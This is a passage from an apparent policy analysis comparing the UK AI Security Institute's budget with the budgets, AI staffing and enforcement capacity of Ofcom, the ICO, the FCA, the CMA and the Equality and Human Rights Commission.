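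The fund's rules also seem to have favoured studies. In its bid, the ONR argued that the project met each part of the international definition of research and development, which requires work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic and transferable. This suggests that the fund, like AISI, drew on research money, which would not normally cover an investigator's casework.

Experience with the Pioneer Fund supports the same conclusion about staffing. The UK government's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 final evaluation report* (2026) draws on interviews with the leaders of all 24 projects in that round. The short projects had five weeks to set up, over Christmas, which made it hard to recruit, and some relied on existing staff and contacts instead.

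The evaluators found strong evidence that the grants had made regulators more willing and able to support innovation, and project leaders said the money had let them do things outside their core work. However, there were few signs that the change had spread beyond the project teams to the wider organisation.

The government knew in February 2024 that regulators had trouble hiring specialists. In addition to the £10 million, it said it would explore giving regulators more flexibility on pay and conditions, which could help them compete with technology companies for engineers.

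## Budgets and AI staff at the main regulators

On 4 February 2026, at an evidence session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne asked three regulators whether they needed more resources, expertise or powers to deal with AI. Their answers matched their budgets fairly closely. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, said AI products were changing extremely fast but Ofcom had the resources to meet the challenge. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, said his organisation could "always use more to do more" but worked within its budget. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, called the lack of resources a significant problem.

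Ofcom and the ICO collect most of their money from the organisations they regulate. The EHRC depends almost entirely on a government grant that has barely changed in cash terms for years.

| Regulator | Main source of money | Annual sum | People working on AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Fees from communications companies | About £190 million (2025–26 estimate) | About 60 AI and machine learning experts (2026) | Investigation of X over its chatbot, Grok |
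| ICO | Fees from organisations that handle personal data | About £100 million (2025–26 estimate) | – | Fine for Clearview AI, a facial recognition company |
| FCA | Fees from financial firms | About £780 million (2025–26) | – | Supervised trials of AI with real customers |
| CMA | The Treasury | More than £100 million (2024–25) | – | Review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI |
| EHRC | Grant-in-aid from the Cabinet Office | £17.157 million (2025–26) | 20 to 25, all part of the time (2023) | Support for an Uber Eats courier's claim |

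The annual sums are not exactly comparable. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* provides the figures for Ofcom and the ICO, which are estimates of the income each body would collect and keep. Their total budgets may be somewhat larger. The EHRC's figure is its day-to-day budget from the government.

The staff numbers are even harder to compare, because Breeze counted specialists, while the EHRC's figure includes anyone who spent some time on AI. Malcolm did not give the committee a headcount for the ICO, and the FCA and the CMA were not at the hearing.

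### Who pays the regulators

Ofcom charges fees to the telecoms companies, broadcasters and postal operators it oversees. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom the job of enforcing the act and let it recover the cost from the largest online services.

The EHRC has also gained duties since 2012. It now enforces gender pay gap reporting and, since October 2024, employers' duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment. But it has nobody to charge for this work, and its grant has stayed about the same.

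The FCA receives no regular government funding. Each year it works out what it needs, consults the industry, and divides the bill among banks, insurers and other firms. To hire ten data scientists, it would have to persuade those firms that the cost is reasonable, but it wouldn't have to compete with hospitals and schools in a Spending Review. The cost would also be a tiny part of its £780 million budget.

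A regulator can fund itself through fees even if it doesn't oversee a single rich industry. Like the EHRC, the ICO covers the whole economy, and it charges nearly every organisation that handles personal data an annual fee. Most payers are small and pay little. In February 2025 ministers raised the fees by about 30%, which took the lowest from £40 to £52 a year. The EHRC's broad remit therefore does not fully explain why it relies on a grant. Parliament could in principle create a similar charge for equality law, although many small employers would resent another bill, and public bodies' payments would still come from taxes.

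Fees give the companies that pay them a reason to argue for a smaller regulator, and ministers still have some control because they set the ICO's fee rates. Ofcom also has to charge each industry roughly what it costs to regulate, so it could not bill broadcasters for investigating a chatbot. Fines do not solve these problems, because most of that money goes to the Treasury.

A grant creates a different difficulty for a body that has to hold the government to account. In May 2024 the EHRC began investigating whether successive work and pensions secretaries had broken equality law in how their department assessed disabled people for benefits. The EHRC's own money comes from another government department. Ali and Pegram considered the commission's independence and funding together in *Reform and renewal of the Equality and Human Rights Commission*, a report that grew out of a policy workshop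 in March 2025.

### Ofcom has the specialists but not the whole remit

Breeze told the committee that Ofcom had concentrated on hiring technologists and had about 100 technology experts and about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He did not say whether the two groups overlapped. At an assumed £100,000 each a year, including pensions and employer's taxes, the 60 AI experts would cost £6 million a year, which is about 3% of Ofcom's estimated fee income and more than a third of the EHRC's entire budget.

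Ofcom estimates that about 150,000 services fall under the Online Safety Act, or 2,500 for each of its AI experts. It cannot inspect them all, so it supervises the largest platforms continuously and keeps its formal powers for cases where that fails. Breeze thought the large companies had responded well, partly because they have staff and money in Britain and want to stay in the market. He was more worried about smaller services abroad. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to such a service, but it had not yet tested that power when he spoke.

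In one of the bigger cases of early 2026, Ofcom was investigating the social media platform X under the Online Safety Act over Grok, its built-in AI chatbot. One question was whether X had properly considered people's privacy, and the ICO was working with Ofcom on the case. Ofcom can afford the staff needed to investigate a large foreign platform, both people who understand how the product generates images and lawyers who can defend the investigation's result.

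Ofcom also recently succeeded in changing how a whole industry works. From July 2025 it required pornography sites, and social media services that pose a high risk to children, to check users' ages. Breeze said many people had doubted companies would comply, because similar attempts abroad had failed. Ofcom listed seven methods it thought could be highly effective, and many services adopted one.

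Ofcom's reach depends on its legal powers as well as its budget. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and providers of pornography. Some AI chatbots and image generators did not fit clearly into any of these categories. If someone makes a harmful image with a standalone app and never posts it, Ofcom may have no power to act, even if its experts understand exactly how the app works.

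The law also limits what Ofcom can do about false information, and hiring another 60 AI experts would not change that. Ofcom can act if the content is part of a crime, such as foreign interference in an election, or is of a type that the law treats as harmful to children. Parliament decided against regulating other legal falsehoods, and Breeze knew of no UK body that regulated them.

Nor does Ofcom have powers over the development of the models themselves. Breeze said its contacts with AISI were useful partly for that reason.

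### The ICO is gaining powers that save it money

The ICO has about half as much fee income as Ofcom and a wider remit. Malcolm said the remit ran from the training of models on personal data to the health apps on people's phones. The same law applies throughout, but ICO staff have to learn how each market works. The ICO therefore focuses on a few areas through an AI and biometrics strategy.

The ICO also relies on companies to do much of the work. Under data protection law, an organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must assess the risks in advance and record its reasoning. If serious risks remain, it must consult the ICO. An ICO investigator looking into a hiring tool can start by asking for the assessment, and a missing or careless one may itself be a breach. Malcolm said early work with developers was among the most effective things the ICO did, because it could influence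 a product before the company finished building it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds two powers that Malcolm expected the ICO to use:

- The ICO can require an organisation to obtain a technical report from an outside expert, at the organisation's own expense.
- It can compel witnesses to answer questions, which it could not do before.

The technical reports could be very useful to a regulator with limited staff. To find out whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly, someone has to test it, examine the training data and work out what is causing any difference. This might take ICO staff months. Under the new Act, the ICO can make the company pay a specialist to do it, so ICO staff only have to check the report. Malcolm said this would let the ICO "look under the hood" at how companies build and test their models.

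With this power, the ICO still needs experts to decide which companies to examine, write questions for the outside specialist and spot a weak report. It may also need them if a company disputes the findings in court. But the power shifts part of the cost of an investigation to the organisation under investigation, as fees do for the regulator's general budget.

Under the same Act, the ICO also has to write a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which will bring together its existing guidance. In February 2026 it was still waiting for ministers to lay the regulations that would start the process.

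The ICO has to answer some new questions. People have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer usually cannot remove one person's data from a trained model, so the ICO has to decide whether a filter that stops the model from revealing the data is good enough. The law also requires organisations to collect only the data they need, yet Malcolm warned that a model trained on too little data can be more biased.

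The case of Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, shows how long enforcement can take. The ICO fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it. The ICO then appealed, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal mostly agreed with the ICO and sent the case back, so the fine's validity was still unsettled more than three years after it was issued. With £100 million a year, the ICO can pursue a case this long, but not against every company that scrapes photographs.

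Swayne also asked how the ICO and Ofcom would balance protection against their duty to consider economic growth. Malcolm did not think the two were in conflict. The ICO has run a sandbox for five years, has an advice service for start-ups, and was using some of the government's one-off money to see whether the sandbox could allow more experiments. This work takes staff time that could go to handling complaints, although good early advice to companies may prevent some complaints.

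### The FCA and the CMA under pressure to help growth

The FCA has by far the largest budget of the five, but AI is a small part of its work. It supervises tens of thousands of firms and deals with issues ranging from pensions advice to money laundering. It has preferred to apply its general rules to AI rather than write special ones. If a lender's software refuses loans unfairly, the firm has broken the same duties to its customers as if an employee had refused them.

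The FCA's best-known AI work is on testing. Besides the sandbox it runs with Nvidia, it started AI Live Testing in 2025, a scheme in which firms try out AI with real customers while FCA staff watch for problems. To do this well, a regulator needs staff who understand both the model and the financial product. Firms pay for these staff through their fees and benefit from the advice, so they have less reason to object than they would if the FCA spent the money investigating them.

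The CMA's position is closer to the EHRC's, because it gets most of its money from the Treasury and has to bid for it. It is much larger, however, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it charge a levy to the technology companies it designates as having great and lasting market power. That money is for regulating those companies, so it would not pay for an inquiry into, say, chatbots that mislead shoppers.

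In December 2023 the CMA began examining whether Microsoft had gained enough control over OpenAI for their partnership to count as a merger. It closed the review in March 2025, after deciding that Microsoft had a good deal of influence but not control. Few regulators could devote that much effort to establishing whether they have jurisdiction, and critics of the CMA objected to how long it took.

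Ministers wanted the CMA to move faster. They replaced its chair in January 2025 and later that year told it to give more weight to growth and investment. The CMA set itself a target of 40 working days for discussions before a formal merger inquiry, down from an average of 65, and promised to clear simple cases in 25 working days. It also planned to cut about a tenth of its staff to stay within its budget. Faster reviews might free some people for other work, but with fewer staff and stricter deadlines, the CMA will probably find it harder to run another long inquiry like the one into OpenAI.

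### Did the EHRC lose 35% of its budget?

Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC's budget had been frozen since 2012 at £17.1 million, which was then the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. She called this "a 35% cut over the last 10 years". The commission's accounts support most of what she said, but not the 35% figure.

According to the EHRC's *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025* (2025), a financial review in 2012 concluded that the commission needed £17.1 million for its basic statutory work, and the budget has been "largely static" since then. It was £17.10 million in 2023–24. In 2024–25 it was £17.50 million, which rose to £17.85 million when the government added £0.35 million for staff costs in October 2024. For 2025–26 the EHRC received £17.157 million. "Frozen" is therefore a fair description over the long run, but in the year Stephenson spoke the budget had fallen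 by 4% in cash terms.

The same accounts show that the EHRC's annual spending stayed between £16.7 million and £17.8 million from 2020–21 onwards. That is consistent with a freeze, but it does not show what the commission received between 2012 and 2020. A review's estimate of what a body needs is also not the same as the budget ministers then give it. The EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2028* dates the fall in its budget from 2010, so the freeze probably followed earlier cuts.

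The size of the real-terms cut depends on the measure of inflation. Using the Bank of England's calculator, the EHRC worked out that £17.1 million in 2012 was equivalent to £24.2 million by the time of its 2024–25 accounts. Its initial 2024–25 budget was £6.7 million lower, a cut of 28%. If prices rose another 3.5% the following year, the equivalent would be about £25 million, and the 2025–26 budget would be 31% lower.

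Stephenson's 35% is higher than either figure. She may have used a different price index, since some have risen much faster than others. Her starting date is also unclear, because she referred both to 2012 and to the last ten years. Or she may have calculated how much the 2024–25 grant would have needed to rise to match the 2012 budget in real terms, which is 38%. A cut of around 30% is the safer figure to quote.

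Even the lower estimate is a large loss for an organisation of this size. The EHRC spent £13.6 million on staff in 2024–25, roughly £70,000 for each full-time post. At that rate, the missing £6.7 million would pay for about 95 people on top of the 200 the EHRC employed on 31 March 2025.

Stephenson expected a small cost-of-living increase for 2026–27 but gave no figure. A 2% rise would take the EHRC's budget to £17.5 million, the same as at the start of 2024–25.

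The EHRC finished 2024–25 £0.58 million under budget, which is awkward for its argument. This was partly because the new London office cost less than expected and the general election delayed some projects. The rest of the underspend was largely due to unfilled vacancies. The commission had begun the year expecting staff costs to exceed its budget by £1 million, so it hired fewer people, and the extra £0.35 million arrived only halfway through the year. The underspend suggests that managers were careful, perhaps too careful, but £0.58 million would have replaced little of the money lost to inflation.

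Staff numbers also fell, by the equivalent of 14.5 full-time posts in a year. Turnover was 13.1%, and most leavers went to better jobs in the Civil Service. This is a particular problem for AI work, because larger departments would want to recruit anyone who has learned both equality law and machine learning.

### How much of the EHRC works on AI

The only published count of the EHRC's AI staff dates from June 2023, when the minister Maria Caulfield said in a written answer that 20 to 25 people at the commission were spending part of their time on how AI affected their area. She did not mention any full-time AI staff. In 2022–23 the commission spent about £160,000 directly on AI, excluding staff costs, or about 1% of its spending that year.

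The full-time equivalent of those 20 to 25 people depends on how much of their time they spent on AI. If 25 of them spent a fifth of their week on it, they would equal five full-time posts and cost about £350,000 a year at the 2024–25 average cost per post. Adding the £160,000 would bring the EHRC's total spending on AI to about half a million pounds, or 3% of its budget. The one-fifth share is a guess, but even if the real share were double, the EHRC would have had the equivalent of ten full-time staff working on AI for the whole of Great Britain.

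Caulfield said that AI was one of the commission's priorities, but that its budget was flat in cash terms for 2023–24 and it would have limited flexibility to spend more on AI that year. The EHRC (2024) reported in its accounts for that year that its budget had not kept up with inflation and that it had given some work a lower priority.

The EHRC was more direct in a statement on its approach to AI, which Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI* dates to 30 April 2024, the deadline for the regulators' AI plans. Smulian, in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*, reported that the EHRC had compared AI with Horizon, the faulty accounting software that led the Post Office to prosecute innocent branch managers. The EHRC warned that some AI systems are many times more powerful and complex than Horizon.

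The EHRC thought the white paper's five principles put too little emphasis on equality and human rights. It said it would need more money to apply them on top of its existing work, and the government had not provided any. The EHRC would take account of the principles when it enforced the law or advised ministers, but it ruled out moving staff from other work to go further. It therefore had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the principles before its strategic plan ended in March 2025.

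The Equality and Human Rights Commission chose three subjects for 2024–25: older and disabled people who struggle to use online local services, AI in recruitment, and police use of facial recognition. The first, digital exclusion, would be a problem even without AI, so the commission was fitting AI into its general work on discrimination rather than treating it as a separate field.

The commission got a fair amount done that year, mostly through advice:

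- It pressed for an urgent inspection of how police forces use facial recognition. The police inspectorate then included new technology, facial recognition among it, in its programme for 2025 to 2029.
- In September 2024 it published a ten-step guide to help public bodies in England consider equality in their decisions, including decisions to buy AI.
- It advised the winners of a government competition to reduce bias in AI systems for health, finance, higher education and recruitment.
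- With the ICO, it updated its guidance on data protection and the duty of public bodies to consider equality.
- In March 2025 it produced a short guide for public bodies in Scotland on questions to ask AI suppliers.

The EHRC also helped write guidance for councils in England on buying AI, after finding in 2022–23 that they needed practical help. It agreed with its partners that the Local Government Association, which represents the councils, should own and publish the guidance. This was a sensible use of a small team, because councils were more likely to see advice from their own association, and the association handled the launch.

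Guidance costs much less than an investigation, and one document can reach hundreds of organisations. But nobody has to follow it. The EHRC reported enforcement action that year over sexual harassment at work, access to music festivals and the treatment of disabled benefit claimants, but its chapter on AI contained only research, advice and guidance.

The EHRC's monitoring of councils gives an idea of how thinly it is spread. Public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality in what they do, including their use of AI. The EHRC reviewed 97 local authorities, about a quarter of the total, and found that only around 16% were doing well and a quarter fell below expectations. It followed up with the worst performers until all of them complied. But its previous review of this kind was in 2012, and councils had started using a great deal of software since then.

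### The Uber Eats case and the cost of going to court

The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier, is the clearest example of what the EHRC can do for one person. He could not log on to work because the app's facial recognition software did not recognise him. Stephenson told the committee that the software was worse at recognising black faces. The EHRC was also concerned that the company had not told Manjang it was deactivating his account or given him an effective way to challenge the decision.

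The commission helped to pay for Manjang's claim at an employment tribunal. Stephenson said he could not otherwise have afforded it, because such cases are expensive and complicated. A claimant has to show how the software treated him compared with other people, and the company holds most of the evidence. Manjang settled with Uber Eats in March 2024 and received a payment, but the settlement did not set a precedent that other couriers could rely on.

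The EHRC cannot support many people in this way. In 2024–25 it spent £534,000 on outside services, including barristers, translation and website improvements. If one difficult AI case cost £100,000 in legal and expert fees, it would take almost a fifth of that money. The commission ran a larger scheme for race discrimination cases, which funded 47 of the 82 applications it received, but it closed the scheme to new applicants in January 2024.

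The number of possible cases is also likely to grow. In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. If 500 employers use the same biased hiring tool, the EHRC may have to deal with the employers rather than the one company that could fix it. A law that let regulators go straight to the developer would help a small regulator more than a large one.

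Under the Equality Act, the EHRC can demand the data behind a system that may be producing discriminatory results. Stephenson mentioned a November 2025 Home Office study of the facial recognition software used with the national police database. It found that the rate of false matches reached 9.9% for black women. She said the way police used the technology was also a problem, because police in London had used live facial recognition more often in areas with large minority ethnic populations. To judge whether that was lawful, the EHRC would need people who could examine police decisions as well as people who could test the algorithm.

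Stephenson's other example came from the benefits system. HM Revenue and Customs had tried to find parents who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases the parents had not left permanently. Some had come home through the Republic of Ireland, where crossing the land border leaves no record, and others had never boarded their flight. She described social security as less well regulated than healthcare, where the EHRC can work through existing health regulators. With more money, she would do more in social security and criminal justice, and would look at how AI could help disabled people.

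The commission has also used AI to save money. When it consulted on a new code of practice in 2025, it received more than 50,000 responses, compared with about 550 for an earlier draft. It used AI to sort the responses by theme, and staff then reviewed them. Stephenson said that doing the work by hand would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds. Critics objected to the EHRC's use of AI, although she thought they were really objecting to the code.

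Stephenson said the EHRC never had the conversation about its AI needs that ministers had promised before the 2025 Spending Review. The committee asked her to send a written list of what more the commission could do and what that would cost.

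## Comparing the sums on a like-for-like basis

Ministers gave AISI ten times as much as they offered all the regulators together in February 2024. Other comparisons range from 130 to 1 in AISI's favour to 18 to 1 in the regulators' favour.

| Comparison | AISI | Regulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline sums, February 2024 | £100 million | £10 million | AISI, 10 to 1 |
| One year's money, per regulator | £50 million | £385,000 | AISI, 130 to 1 |
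| Whole budget, EHRC, 2025–26 | £66 million | £17.157 million | AISI, 3.8 to 1 |
| Whole budgets, five main regulators, 2025–26 | £66 million | About £1.19 billion | Regulators, 18 to 1 |
| Estimated spending on AI, Ofcom | £66 million | £11 million | AISI, 6 to 1 |
| Estimated spending on AI, EHRC | £66 million | £0.5 million | AISI, 130 to 1 |
| AI specialists, Ofcom | Over 100 | About 60 | AISI, 1.7 to 1 |

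The estimates of spending on AI allow the closest like-for-like comparison, but they are the least certain because they depend on assumptions about staff time and pay.

### From totals to yearly amounts

Each sum was probably meant to cover two financial years. On that basis, AISI had £50 million a year and the regulators had £5 million, so the ratio stays at 10 to 1. An equal split between 13 regulators would have given each about £770,000 in total, or £385,000 a year. If a specialist cost £100,000 a year, that would have paid for three or four at each regulator for two years.

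The two periods overlap only in 2024–25. In 2025–26, the regulators would have had £5 million and AISI £66 million, a ratio of 13 to 1 in AISI's favour. The government actually awarded £3.6 million from the AI Capability Fund that year, which raises the ratio to 18 to 1. The regulators' £10 million would have run out after March 2026, while AISI still had £60 million a year until 2030. That difference probably matters more than the ratios to a body deciding whether to hire permanent staff.

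The £50 million is the weakest of these figures. In its February 2026 budget memorandum, DSIT (2026) recorded no research spending by AISI in 2024–25 and explained that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". AISI had opened in November 2023, so DSIT presumably meant that the institute first had its own budget line in April 2025.

DSIT also raised the institute's 2025–26 budget to £69 million in that memorandum. The budget therefore fell by £9 million, or 13%, to £60 million the following year, as DSIT (2026) confirmed in May. Using £69 million instead of £66 million would raise AISI's ratios by about 5%.

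### Whole budgets

AISI's £66 million was nearly four times the EHRC's £17.157 million. The gap in AI funding was even larger, because all of AISI's money went on AI, while the EHRC also had to cover sexual harassment, disability benefits and the rest of equality law.

For 2026–27, DSIT expected Ofcom to collect and keep about £231 million, nearly four times AISI's £60 million, and the ICO about £121 million, roughly twice AISI's amount. Most of the two regulators' income has nothing to do with AI.

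Ofcom's income was due to rise by about £41 million and the ICO's by £21 million, compared with DSIT's estimates for the year before. The combined increase is slightly more than AISI's entire budget for 2026–27, and the ICO's increase alone is larger than the EHRC's budget. The claim that Britain funded AISI and neglected the regulators is therefore fairly accurate for the EHRC, but not for Ofcom or the ICO.

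AISI's total also needs adjusting, because the institute passes some of its money to outside researchers. The AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million but doesn't say over how many years. Even if the institute had paid out £15 million in 2025–26 alone, it would have kept £51 million, three times the EHRC's budget.

Outside funders add to what AISI can do. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Support from Microsoft and others brought the project's total funding to more than £27 million. OpenAI's share equals a third of the EHRC's annual budget. The EHRC could hardly accept a similar gift from a company it might have to investigate, although AISI does test OpenAI's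 models.

### What a regulator spends on AI alone

None of the five regulators' budget figures separates out AI, so the best available method is to start from staff. Ofcom is the easiest case because it has given a number of specialists, about 60. The rest of the estimate depends on these assumptions:

1. All 60 work full-time on AI and cost £100,000 a year each, or £6 million.
2. Every two specialists need one lawyer, investigator or policy official, at £80,000 a year. Thirty of them cost £2.4 million.
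3. Offices, computers and outside services add 30% to the staff bill, or £2.5 million.

The total is £10.9 million, about 6% of Ofcom's estimated fee income for 2025–26 and a sixth of AISI's budget.

The first assumption is the weakest, because some of the specialists may be building software for Ofcom's own use or working on radio spectrum. If they spend only half their time on regulating AI, the estimate falls to £5.5 million and the ratio rises to 12 to 1. But Ofcom also has about 100 technology experts. If they are not the same people as the specialists and all of them work on AI, the same method gives £29 million and a ratio of just over 2 to 1. AISI's figure is larger in each case, but the ratio could be anywhere in that range.

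The EHRC's figure of £0.5 million depends on a guess that the 25 staff who worked on AI part-time spent a fifth of their time on it. If they spent two-fifths, the figure would be £0.86 million, and AISI's would be 77 times as large instead of about 130 times.

On these estimates, Ofcom spends about 20 times as much on AI as the EHRC does, a wider gap than the one between Ofcom and AISI.

The difference in specialist staff is smaller than the difference in money. AISI has over 100 technical experts and Ofcom has about 60. AISI's £66 million therefore comes to at most £660,000 per expert, compared with about £180,000 at Ofcom on the central estimate. Higher salaries can explain only part of this gap. AISI also awards grants and pays outside organisations to help with its tests, and Ofcom has little need to do either in its AI work.

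### Inflation and the EHRC's starting point

Inflation does not affect the ratio between two budgets in the same year, because a pound buys the same for both bodies. It matters when comparing one body's budgets from different years.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, described a 35% cut to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. This implies that the EHRC's budget, now £17.1 million, was once about £26.3 million in today's prices (£17.1 million ÷ 0.65), or £9.2 million a year more. If ministers restored all of that money, AISI's 2025–26 budget would still be two and a half times the EHRC's.

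The extra £120 million that ministers promised AISI in October 2026 would cover the EHRC's whole budget for seven years, or the missing £9.2 million a year for 13 years.

Stephenson started from 2012, which is a poor choice because the review that year only found that £17.1 million "would be adequate", and the actual budget stayed higher for several years. A minister described the review's finding to MPs in a 2017 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Equality and Human Rights Commission*, 2017). PSI, an international federation of public service unions, reported that the EHRC had agreed to a 25% cut over four years, which would take its budget to £17.4 million by 2020. An MP cited the same 25% in the Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 1st March 2017*, 2017).

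If that was a cut in cash terms, the budget was about £23.2 million when the cut began. The long freeze therefore dates from about 2020, not 2012. Assuming prices rose by 37% between 2016 and 2025, £23.2 million would be worth nearly £32 million in 2025, and the 2025–26 grant was 46% below that. The smaller estimates, of around 30%, compare the grant with what the 2012 review thought the commission needed, rather than with what it had been getting.

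Going back further makes the cut look even larger but the comparison less fair. PSI gave the 2007 budget as £70 million, four times the present one, but some of that money paid for work the commission no longer does. It lost its helpline for people facing discrimination in 2012 and has also stopped giving grants to other organisations, as the National Audit Office's *Briefing for the Women and Equalities Committee* (2017) explains.

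### Did AISI's money come from the regulators?

AISI would have taken money directly from a regulator only if both drew on the same budget for the same kind of spending and the regulator's share fell as AISI's rose.

The EHRC fails this test because its budget was already due to reach roughly its present level by 2020, three years before AISI opened. Its grant fell by about £0.7 million in 2025–26, the year AISI got its own budget line, but the EHRC's money came from the Cabinet Office and AISI's from DSIT.

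Ofcom and the ICO were closer to AISI in the accounts, because DSIT sponsored both and put them under the same budget heading as its spending on AI, "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors". However, both are funded mainly by fees, and their fee income rose while AISI's budget fell.

Funding for AISI most plausibly competed directly with funding for regulators in the case of the £10 million and the AI Capability Fund that followed. DSIT controlled this money, and the fund seems to have used research money, as AISI does. DSIT could probably have given regulators more for studies and software by giving AISI less. AISI's budget was not on DSIT's list of ring-fenced budgets, whose savings DSIT could not use elsewhere without the Treasury's permission.

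DSIT could also have sent research money to another department. In 2025–26 it transferred £43.1 million from its life sciences budget to the health department and the Scottish and Welsh governments. A similar transfer to the Cabinet Office could have paid for EHRC research into, say, better ways to detect bias in hiring software.

The capital funding could not have paid for the EHRC's lawyers to take up complaints, because the Treasury does not normally let departments move capital into day-to-day budgets. Under HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025), a department seeking an exception must make the same case as it would for a claim on the Reserve, the Treasury's contingency fund. The previous government worked under similar controls, since HM Treasury's *Consolidated Budgeting Guidance 2023-24* also covered moves of this kind.

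The Treasury does allow exceptions to its rule. DSIT's day-to-day budget for 2026–27 included £21.5 million switched from capital for cloud computing, which is more than the EHRC's whole budget. This may have been largely an accounting matter, because renting computing power is a running cost, whereas buying machines is capital spending. It is therefore a weak precedent for moving money from AI research to legal casework.

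Another Treasury rule seems to help the regulators. A department that proposes a policy must work out what it will cost other departments and agree with them who will pay. If they cannot agree, the proposing department normally pays. HM Treasury described these principles as "long-standing". There is a good argument that DSIT should have settled the EHRC's costs with the EHRC's sponsor department before publishing the white paper. Ministers could reply that the white paper's principles were voluntary and so created no new cost, although that would suggest the principles were less useful.

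There is little evidence that AISI's budget directly displaced a regulator's, and the dates rule it out as the cause of the EHRC's main cut. Conservative and Labour governments both made a political choice, not forced by the fiscal rules, to find new money for AISI while leaving the EHRC's grant almost flat in cash terms. The chancellor could have increased the EHRC's grant without cutting AISI's budget. An extra £9.2 million a year is about 0.06% of the £15 billion margin by which the government expected in October 2026 to meet its rule on day-to-day spending.

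AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. If the Cabinet Office also keeps sponsoring the EHRC, it will have to argue for both budgets at the next spending review, which may make the choice between them more direct.

### Competition for specialist staff

AISI could also have weakened the regulators by hiring people they needed, and there is some circumstantial evidence that it did. DSIT's AI staff, including AISI's, grew about eightfold during 2023, while regulators were struggling to recruit specialists. Most of the people who left the EHRC in 2024–25 went to the Civil Service, of which AISI is part.

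None of this shows that anyone left a regulator for AISI. The EHRC's leavers came from every kind of job, and a lawyer or policy officer could have gone to almost any department. To show that AISI and the regulators competed for staff, one would need to know where the regulators' AI specialists went, or which candidates turned down a regulator's offer and joined AISI instead.

The jobs overlap only partly. Someone who can design a statistical test for bias in a chatbot could do the same for a hiring tool, so AISI and the EHRC might both want to employ them. But the EHRC has little use for an expert in biological weapons, and AISI has little use for a discrimination lawyer. Technology companies and banks also want machine learning engineers, so the regulators would have trouble recruiting them even if AISI did not exist.

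Pay is probably the larger obstacle. The EHRC spends an average of about £70,000 per post. If a machine learning specialist costs £150,000, the figure assumed earlier for AISI's experts, five would cost £750,000, or 4.4% of the commission's budget. Each would cost more than twice the commission's average, and it might still lose them. Ofcom has hired AI specialists in the same labour market, which suggests that a regulator with enough money can compete.

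### Why equal sums would be the wrong target

Giving AISI and the regulators the same amount would make little sense, because their work costs different amounts. Consider a modest AI enforcement unit at the EHRC, with the following assumed annual costs:

- £0.5 million for five machine learning specialists at £100,000 each.
- £0.7 million for ten lawyers and investigators at £70,000 each.
- £1 million to support ten difficult court or tribunal cases.
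- £0.5 million for independent tests of ten AI systems.

That comes to £2.7 million a year, which is 16% of the EHRC's budget and would transform its work on AI. At AISI, the same sum would pay for only 18 experts at £150,000 each, with nothing left for computing or outside specialists.

Giving the EHRC £66 million for AI would be just as odd. That would pay for 660 cases at £100,000 each, but the commission's scheme for race discrimination cases received only 82 applications. The commission would need years to recruit enough people to spend the money sensibly.

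Giving each of the 13 regulators a unit like this would cost £35 million a year in total, a little over half of AISI's 2025–26 budget. The actual total should be lower, because Ofcom already has more specialists than the unit would provide and smaller regulators could share staff.

The costs also grow for different reasons. AISI has to test models from a fairly small number of developers, and its costs rise as they release more models and as dangerous abilities become harder to measure. Its findings on one model can be useful to every organisation that builds on that model. The EHRC's potential workload depends on how many employers, councils and police forces use AI, even if many of them use the same product.

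A better test is whether each body can afford the work the government expects of it. The EHRC has a strong case for more money, because £0.5 million a year is very little for a regulator that covers the whole economy. Ofcom says it already has enough. AISI is harder to judge, because ministers added £120 million to its budget without publishing an estimate of what testing the next generation of models would cost.

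## Who objected to the balance, and how ministers replied

Critics of the funding made three complaints. Some thought the regulators' £10 million was too small. Others thought ministers focused so much on catastrophic risk that they neglected present harms. A third group thought a policy that relied on regulators would fail if the regulators lacked money and powers. Hardly anyone wanted ministers to cut AISI's funding, but the government devoted much of its reply to defending the institute.

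### £10 million and Microsoft's turnover

The best-known objection came from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). It was published on 28 May, a few days after Sunak called a general election, so the MPs addressed it to the next government. They called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" and compared it with the income of AI developers. If the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish AI plans shared the money equally, each would get about £714,000, which the MPs calculated was 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

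The number is striking, but it is a poor test of what regulators need. Microsoft's UK turnover, about £8.4 billion on the committee's figures, covers everything the company sells here, and a regulator does not need to match a company's income to regulate it. Even if ministers had offered £100 million, each regulator's share would have been less than 0.1% of Microsoft's turnover. The comparison makes more sense for court cases, because a company that size can afford to fight for years. LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) reports that Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, drew the same contrast when he called the regulators "under-resourced" compared with the developers.

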